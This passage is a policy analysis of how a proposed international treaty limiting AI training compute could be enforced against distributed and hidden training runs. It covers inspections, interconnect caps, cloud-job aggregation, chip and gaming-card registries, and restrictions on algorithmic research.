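Rewards are much less useful against governments, which is why Rahman rates them "low" there. An engineer on a military base may have no safe way to contact a foreign inspector, and could face prison for trying.

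The US Senate passed a bill along these lines in 2026, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. Officials would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of it becoming law and start investigating credible reports within 60 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill went to the House of Representatives, which doesn't appear to have voted on it. The bill would cover smuggled chips but not illegal training, so Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

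### Short-notice inspections

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could demand inspections of suspicious sites or of sites chosen at random. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

Nuclear inspectors had a list of places to visit, but a cluster of 16 chips could be in almost any office, workshop or warehouse. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need more than 55 years to check a thousand buildings. A treaty could allow many more visits, but random searches would still be a poor way to find small clusters. Inspections are useful mainly after an informant, a sales record or a missing chip has led inspectors to an address.

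Rahman advises inspectors to visit all suspected sites at the same time if evidence from one site points to others, because a run can continue after losing some nodes and inspecting one site first would warn staff at the others.

Rahman also wants investigators to trace payments and audit companies they suspect of hiding chip purchases. He thinks it is easy to detect a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A $1.6 million purchase stands out much less, since many ordinary businesses and universities spend that much on computers.

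### What an evader gains by splitting up

For a very large training run, the choice is between a few visible sites and many hidden ones that take more people to operate. The biggest network in Rahman's simulation would draw about 75 megawatts if all its chips were in one place, and satellites would probably find it. Spreading the chips over 4,706 sites would avoid detection by satellite but require purchases, repairs and staff on a scale that is very hard to keep secret.

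Satellites might miss smaller runs even if all the chips were in one place. The 544 chips of the 34-cluster network would draw only about half a megawatt. An evader could put them in a single building, which would avoid the efficiency lost to slow connections and require fewer staff. At the speed and utilisation Rahman assumes, about 200 chips in one building could perform 10^25 operations in two years.

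Splitting a run of this size mainly gives the evader a legal excuse. An inspector who finds an unregistered cluster of 200 H100s needs no further proof, because the cluster is illegal whatever it is doing. A cluster of 16 is legal by itself, so the inspector still has to connect it to the others. The ban could reduce this advantage by making it easier to demand records from operators of small clusters when there is good reason to suspect them.

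The measures against hidden clusters therefore work best against runs that need thousands of chips. They offer much less protection against runs of 10^24 FLOP, for which an evader needs only a few dozen chips and a few trusted people.

### Keeping declared chips out of a secret run

If hidden chips became hard to get, an evader might try to use chips in registered data centres. Their owners could claim to be running finished models for customers while training a new one. Detecting this is part of the first of Koopmanschap and Barten's jobs, and inspectors have more information than they would about hidden chips because they know where these chips are.

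One approach is to limit how fast groups of chips in a data centre can exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype under the supervision of Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty. It relies on the fact that copies of a finished model can answer users without communicating with each other, while copies in training have to share their updates. For a model with 671 billion parameters, they estimate that ordinary training needs on the order of 100 gigabytes a second between nodes, while a node of 72 chips answering users needs 1 to 2 megabytes a second.

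The researchers tested the idea on two machines with two GPUs each. Ordinary training of a model with 8 billion parameters sent about 2 gigabytes a second between the machines. Generating text needed about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes. They set their threshold at 1 megabyte a second, high enough for all the legitimate work once the model had loaded.

They then tried to get past the threshold with DiLoCo, synchronising the two machines only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, and the monitor detected them.

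This is a promising result from a very small test. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only basic DiLoCo, and newer methods send much less data. Their monitor also runs as ordinary software on the data centre's machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. A real system would need equipment that the operator couldn't alter. Reinforcement learning might still be possible under the limit, because it consists mostly of generating text, which the limit is designed to allow.

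The cap also does not restrict training inside one group of chips. A group of 72 H100s could reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP by itself in about 13 months at 40 percent utilisation. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to keep the groups small or check what each one was doing.

These caps differ from limits on internet speed, which Rahman rejects. Officials don't know where hidden clusters are, so they would have to slow everybody's connection to be sure of affecting them. A cap between declared chips affects only data centres that inspectors already monitor, so it can't slow a hidden cluster, but it can be much stricter than any limit the public would accept. The prototype's threshold is equal to 8 megabits a second, less than a tenth of the home connection in Rahman's simulation. Rahman estimates that cutting the connections in a distributed run from 100 to 10 megabits a second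 would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

### Adding up rented computing power

An evader could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each job below the limit. To catch this, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. The companies wouldn't need to see customers' code or data.

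The method has two stages. First, a provider checks each job against three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. The provider classes a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit, because several smaller jobs may be parts of one training run. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

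The second stage looks for jobs that might be parts of one run. It adds up a customer's consecutive jobs, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total is above the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job as something else wouldn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. They would rather investigate some innocent customers than miss a real training run. Their method would also catch the ten successive runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, because it adds up the jobs in a sequence even when each is legal by itself.

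Seferis and Fist haven't tested any of this on real cloud records, and some of their assumptions fit a high limit better than a low one. They assume, for example, that fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training. That may be true at 10^26 FLOP, but a great many companies own enough chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP. At that lower limit, the speed threshold would also have to be about as low as the peak speed of 8 to 11 H100s, so providers would flag anyone who rented two standard eight-chip servers. The method also depends on knowing who really controls each account, and it can't detect chips that an evader owns.

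It also has a gap that Seferis and Fist point out themselves. If a customer trains several models at the same time without exchanging data between them and joins them afterwards, the second stage would not connect the jobs. BAR and KALAVAI both work roughly this way, though only on small models so far. Seferis and Fist recommend that governments follow this research closely, and think that checks built into the chips may become necessary if it succeeds at a larger scale. A provider could instead add up all of a customer's possible training jobs, whether or not they exchange data, but it would then flag many companies that were training unrelated models.

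## Whether closing the gap brings ordinary computers under the ban

Inspectors can't easily find a few dozen hidden AI chips, so governments that want to enforce a low limit on training runs may try to control smaller amounts of hardware. Critics expect this to end with controls on everybody's computer. A ban would reach large data centres first, then small clusters of AI chips, single AI servers and gaming graphics cards before it reached ordinary computers.

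Distributed training and better algorithms both push a ban further down this list. Distributed training lets an evader combine small amounts of hardware, and better algorithms reduce the total needed. Distributed training alone probably wouldn't extend the ban past AI chips, but better algorithms could extend it to the end of the list.

### The complaint that 16 chips is already too few

Some people think the draft treaty reaches too far down from the start. One reader calculated how long the largest unregistered cluster would take to match the biggest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each of 16 H100s performs 10^15 operations a second at 50 percent utilisation, the time is

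5 × 10^26 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds

or 1,981 years. The reader argued that runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, so the threshold could safely rise to about 64 H100s. A cluster of 64 would still need about 50 years to train a frontier model, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

The arithmetic is right, but one of the drafters replied that the treaty limits runs to 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower. At the reader's assumed speed, 16 H100s would reach that limit in four years, or in two with 8-bit precision. With 8-bit precision, 64 H100s would reach it in six months, so their owner could break the limit without splitting the run.

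The calculation also assumes that the evader has only one cluster. About 980 clusters of 16 H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 operations in the 740 days that Rahman allows if splitting the work didn't reduce their efficiency, but in practice it would reduce it a great deal. Another reader pointed out that 16 chips don't have enough memory to train a frontier model, and even the largest network in Rahman's simulation produced a model far weaker than Grok 4. The possibility of joining clusters is therefore a weak answer to the objection unless the ban is meant to prevent runs as small as 10^24 FLOP, in which case it is a good one.

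The reader's weakest assumption is that algorithms will improve only tenfold in 50 years. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, the 1,981-year run would become a one-year run after about seven years. At the slower pace Rahman assumes under a treaty, the same reduction would take about 19 years.

### Large data centres and small clusters

Any limit on training runs requires governments to control large data centres. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to declare their clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their hardware but would have to accept monitoring.

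The draft rules cover every supercomputer, whatever its owner uses it for. They also cover military and intelligence data centres that do no AI work, though less intrusive inspections could be negotiated for these.

The draft sets the registration threshold as low as 16 H100-equivalents because a much larger unregistered cluster could reach the run limit by itself. The rule would most affect university research groups with slightly more than 16, which might have to move their chips to a bigger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because many people already rent computing power that way. Moving would be harder for a laboratory that can't let its data leave the building.

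### Single servers and single chips

Distributed training gives governments a reason to set the threshold below 16. Scher and colleagues already say that it might have to fall to 8. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses 16. According to a note in the draft, this is twice the book's "clearly-safe limit".

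Halving the threshold wouldn't do much to stop distributed training. Two clusters of 16 H100s can reach the run limit in two years, and so could four clusters of eight, with somewhat greater losses, so an evader would still need only about 32 chips. To do much more, governments would have to track individual AI chips instead of looking only for clusters.

Under the draft, governments would only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered requiring people to register every such chip and sale, but decided against it because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. Rahman, however, recommends registering every AI chip.

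A registry like that would affect small companies, university departments and the few individuals who own an AI server. They would have to fill in forms when they bought, moved or sold a chip, and might be visited occasionally. Rahman rates the burden on people who aren't training illegally as "low" for a registry with location checks, for inspections and for his proposed memory limit. That seems reasonable while an H100 costs about $30,000 and few people own one.

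The burden will grow even if the threshold stays the same, because chips are getting faster. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, while an older server with eight H100s has only half that much computing power. If chip designers kept making chips faster, a single desktop computer could eventually exceed the threshold. This is partly why the draft would also restrict research on faster AI chips.

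### Gaming cards and the RTX 4090

Covering gaming cards would be the first step to affect large numbers of ordinary people. These cards use the same basic technology as AI chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They avoid drawing one by adding up the speed of any chips that someone could use to train or run AI models.

The drafters' supporters sometimes make the difference sound larger than it is. The online material for the book describes AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than "standard computers", meaning machines that rely on ordinary processors (CPUs). One reader objected that the comparison should be with graphics cards, because a ban would reach them long before it reached CPUs. A drafter who had helped write the passage largely agreed, and thought the best gaming cards were probably less than ten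 times slower than an H100. The drafter also expected the treaty to control the desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI.

In the same exchange, the drafter accepted that the treaty might have to ban top gaming cards and thought the cost would be tolerable. But banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The drafter also admitted having no firm view on what should count as an AI chip, which the treaty leaves to its technical body to decide.

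US export controls already treat the most powerful gaming cards differently from the rest. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip exports to China and several other countries. The rule was based on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The draft treaty uses the same measure and gives an H100 a score of 15,840. The American rule exempted chips that weren't meant for data centres, but only if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, scored about 5,300 and needed a licence. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China that stayed under the limit.

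This case shows that a speed limit meant for AI hardware can also cover a gaming card, though the effect can be narrow. Cheaper gaming cards stayed on sale, and nobody in the United States had to register or give up a 4090. The rule restricted exporters, so regulators needed no information about owners. A ban that required the authorities to know where the cards were would be much more intrusive.

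One RTX 4090 is about a third of an H100-equivalent by the treaty's measure. Forty-eight of them in the same building would add up to about 16 H100-equivalents, so a large gaming venue or an animation studio could have to register if its cards counted as AI chips. MIRI describes the limits as "excluding most household and personal use". That is clearly right for households, but some ordinary businesses would still need an exemption.

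### How many home computers a prohibited run would need

It would take hundreds of AI chips to reach the run limit quickly, and many more home computers. MIRI puts the capacity of an H100 at 3 to 10 times that of most consumer PC hardware. Suppose an evader wants to perform 10^24 operations in 100 days:

1. One H100 at 40 percent utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
2. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.4 × 10^21.
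3. The run therefore needs about 290 H100s.
4. At 3 to 10 PCs for each H100, it needs roughly 900 to 2,900 PCs.

MIRI's ratio probably fits a good gaming PC better than it fits an ordinary laptop. In the exchange about gaming cards, the drafter guessed that an H100 was between 3 and 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI work. If the figure is 300, the same run would need about 87,000 laptops.

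These figures assume that home computers work as efficiently as chips in a data centre, but home computers have too little memory for that. A run of 10^24 FLOP suits a model of about 91 billion parameters, and training one takes 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in Rahman's simulation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and many good gaming cards have 16. If every PC had to hold the whole model, the model could have only about 1 billion parameters. Training a model that small with 10^24 operations would take about 150 trillion tokens, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used, and the model would still be poor.

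About 80 PCs would therefore have to share each copy of the model and pass data to each other over the internet at every step. Pluralis-8B, which was also split among distant machines, ran its chips at 20.5 percent of peak speed. At that rate, the evader would need roughly 1,700 to 5,700 PCs to exceed the run limit.

Averaging many copies of a model also wastes compute, so the evader would need more PCs to match the quality of a model trained in one place with 10^24 FLOP. Under Epoch AI's rough rule, eight times as many copies require 1.5 times as much compute. That raises the estimate to between 3,500 and 16,000 PCs. If the PCs were on for only eight hours a day, the evader would need three times as many.

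A secret group would struggle to assemble that many home computers, though an open project like Folding@home had far more. An evader also has little reason to try as long as 32 AI chips can do the same job in two years. Gaming PCs become attractive mainly if a registry makes AI chips very hard to get, which could create some pressure to control gaming cards too. But the evader would still have to recruit thousands of owners, any of whom could report the run.

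Governments could control gaming cards without taking them away from people. They could require shops to report bulk orders, make manufacturers limit how well the cards train AI models, or stop companies from selling the fastest ones. These measures would affect game players, film studios and scientists who use the cards for other purposes, but officials wouldn't need to inspect homes.

### All computers

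Controls on every computer would make sense only if one laptop, or a modest number of them, could train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor or restrict devices that billions of people own. They might require software that reports what each computer is doing, or processors that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. A rule against keeping many computers in one place would be useless if a single laptop could train such a model.

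Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. This matters because they expect inspectors to keep control of known chips only if the treaty is limited to AI chips. Older and general-purpose chips lack the built-in security that remote monitoring needs. They think inspectors might be able to verify some of these chips with external equipment, but it is an open question whether that would work in every case.

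Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it would work. They agree with the critics that a ban on everyone's computers would be intolerable, but disagree with them about whether a treaty can work without one.

The draft's export rules already cover ordinary computers. Article VI would stop member countries from selling "advanced computer chips" to countries outside the treaty unless the technical body authorised and tracked the sale. The definition includes any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The 28-nanometre process has been in use since about 2011, so the definition covers the main processor of almost any recent phone or laptop. People in member countries wouldn't notice, because members could still trade non-AI chips freely with each other, but people in a country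 that refused to join might find it hard to buy a new computer.

Slowing everyone's internet connection, which Rahman rejects, would also affect ordinary people without stopping governments, which could lay their own cables.

### How quickly better algorithms would lower the limit

Scher and colleagues explain that if a given level of ability takes a third as much compute each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored also shrinks to a third. The time until a particular machine becomes as important as 16 H100s are today is

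T = log(16 / s) / log(r)

where s is the machine's speed in H100-equivalents and r is the yearly improvement. For a gaming card with a third of an H100's speed and a threefold yearly improvement, T is log(48) / log(3), or about three and a half years.

Published estimates of r range from 3 to 60, partly because researchers measure different things. Scher and colleagues use 3, a historical average for the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level. Much higher figures tend to come from comparing new, small models with older frontier models that got the same test scores. These comparisons also include gains from better data and from learning from larger models, and some of those gains might not be available under a ban. A high test score can also make a small model look more capable than it is.

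The table shows what these rates imply, with a rate of 16 as an intermediate case. Rahman assumes the slowest rate under a treaty. The last four columns show when the unmonitored limit would have to fall to the speed of each machine.

| Yearly improvement | Tenfold fall in compute | Server with eight H100s | Top gaming card (1/3 of an H100) | Weaker PC (1/10) | Slow laptop (1/300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
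| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 1.7 years | 9.5 years | 12.5 years | 21 years |
| 3 times | 25 months | 8 months | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3 months | 17 months | 22 months | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2 months | 11 months | 15 months | 2.1 years |

The run limits would have to fall as well. After a little over four years of threefold yearly improvement, a run small enough to need no permission today would produce a model as capable as one trained at the current legal limit. If the limits had not fallen, hobbyists would be legally training models that the treaty was written to prevent.

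These dates depend on 16 H100s being exactly the right threshold today, and nobody knows whether it is. If governments could safely have set it ten times higher, every machine would stay exempt for 25 months longer at the threefold rate, or 5.7 years longer at Rahman's rate. The proposals by Miotti and Aguirre would allow runs a thousand times larger than the draft does. If that is safe, the extra time triples to a little over six years at the threefold rate. Even a margin that large would run out within a decade if algorithms keep improving that fast.

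Faster hardware would bring the dates forward. Rahman expects hardware to improve by 6 percent a year under a treaty. If gaming cards became faster at that rate, the nine and a half years in the table would shrink to a little over eight.

A single discovery could also change the dates suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the safe cluster from 16 H100s to about two.

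A ban might also slow progress without any special rules for researchers, because developers test new algorithms by training models. If approval procedures made large experiments rare, useful discoveries might become rarer too. But governments can't rely on this, since some ideas need only small experiments.

### Restricting research instead

Scher and colleagues want to stop algorithms from improving so that the hardware limits can stay where they are. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to prevent superintelligence for long. Article VIII of the draft would restrict four kinds of research:

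- Better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would make models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute needed.
- Distributed or decentralised training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the compute limits.
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
- Faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

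The technical body would class each restricted project as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work if they let officials review it. Governments would have to prohibit banned work and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

Under a separate rule, any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before the run. If a developer used an unfamiliar and much better algorithm, that would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

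To enforce the research rules, governments would have to watch people as well as machines. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers working with ordinary computers on a completely different approach to AI would be very hard to find.

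### Whether the article covers low-communication training

Article VIII almost certainly covers DiLoCo and similar methods, at least when researchers try to improve them. It names distributed training, and the first half of that clause applies whatever the researcher intends. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep training going when chips fail, but the same technique could help someone train a model outside monitored facilities.

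A method that helps people exceed the run limit would probably be found to "enable ASI development", because Article II presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the limits is trying to create superintelligence. That presumption makes it difficult for a researcher to argue that a method good enough for 10^24 FLOP falls outside the ban because models of that size already exist and aren't superintelligent. The technical body could settle the matter by classifying the method.

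Merging is a less certain case, because researchers rarely study it as a way around compute limits, and separate runs in registered data centres take place inside monitored facilities. If merging saved a lot of compute, the rule on more efficient training could cover it, but a ban meant to cover merging should name it.

Even a perfectly enforced research ban couldn't close the gap that already exists. Rahman based his estimate of $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP on published methods, and anyone can download the papers and much of the code. The article might stop universities from teaching those methods, but people would still know them. The article would be more useful against future improvements, such as methods that let thousands of home computers train a large model with little loss. Research restrictions would therefore complement a chip registry, which deals with what evaders can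 do now.

### The cost to open science

The research rules would directly affect far fewer people than a ban on gaming cards, but would affect them much more severely. A game player with a slower graphics card can still play games, while a scientist who works on training methods might have to change fields and could face penalties for publishing a result. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the damage outside AI negligible, but expect the rules to be "somewhat broad within AI".

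It would be hard to keep them narrower than that. Belilovsky and colleagues found that changing the optimiser greatly reduced the losses from using many replicas, and optimisers matter to everyone who trains a neural network. Under Article VIII, a paper on optimisers might need a security review even if its authors had never thought about distributed training. Low-communication methods also have legitimate uses, such as letting hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records.

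The rules could even hinder the people trying to enforce the ban. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had to run DiLoCo to test whether their network monitor could detect it, and Rahman published a simulator that anyone can use to study evasion. The technical body could allow such work as controlled research, but outsiders would find it harder to check the results if the details stayed secret. Secrecy would be a particular problem because the treaty's limits should follow the evidence about what small clusters can do.

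Scher and colleagues look to nuclear weapons for a precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

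Cryptography may be a closer comparison, because it is also mathematics and software that many people can use. The United States treated it as a military technology and used export rules to limit its wider use until 1996. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for restricting research, but the case also shows that such restrictions can end. They caution that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work.

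Another precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, relied on researchers' consent. Biologists there agreed to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI researchers might accept similar limits if most of them came to believe the danger was real. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This approach would be less oppressive than constant surveillance, but it wouldn't stop someone determined to continue alone.

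### When the ban would have to widen

The argument that the ban must keep widening is strong if the ban has to last for decades and can't tolerate a single failure. Scher and colleagues accept both conditions, since they want a treaty that could last for decades if necessary and write that a superintelligence project "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Humans learn from far less data than current AI models, so algorithms much more efficient than today's probably exist. Someone is likely to find some of them eventually, and each discovery would make smaller hardware dangerous.

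Existing models could make the problem worse, because a legal model that is good enough at AI research could help an evader find better algorithms without any illegal training. The draft mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people use finished models would take more invasive measures. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't yet capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement can quickly go out of date. If such a model could run on a gaming PC, governments would have a reason to control gaming PCs even if nobody could use them for training.

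The ban wouldn't have to widen nearly as far if it were temporary. If algorithms improved by 50 percent a year, the safe cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about two over a five-year ban, so the rules would reach single AI servers but not gaming cards. After ten years, the safe cluster would be a little over a quarter of an H100, which the fastest gaming cards would exceed but most laptops wouldn't. If algorithms instead improved threefold a year, the rules would reach PCs with a tenth of an H100's speed within five years.

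Governments could also decide to accept some violations. A small illegal run is most worrying if it could produce something far more dangerous than the models people already have. If superintelligence would take several more discoveries and a much larger run, inspectors could concentrate on AI chips and leave home computers alone. Scher and colleagues would reject this because nobody can predict how much compute a dangerous model needs. But anyone who accepts a small risk, or thinks the danger lies well beyond current models, has much less reason to extend the ban to consumer hardware.

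For a long ban with no tolerance for failure, the result depends on how well governments can slow research. Rahman's figure of 50 percent annual improvement in algorithms is well below the historical trend. He chose it after corresponding with the drafters, who intend to stop progress completely, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. Governments would have to hold improvement to about 14 percent a year to keep the fastest current gaming cards outside the ban for 30 years, or to about 33 percent to keep only the slow laptops in the table outside it.
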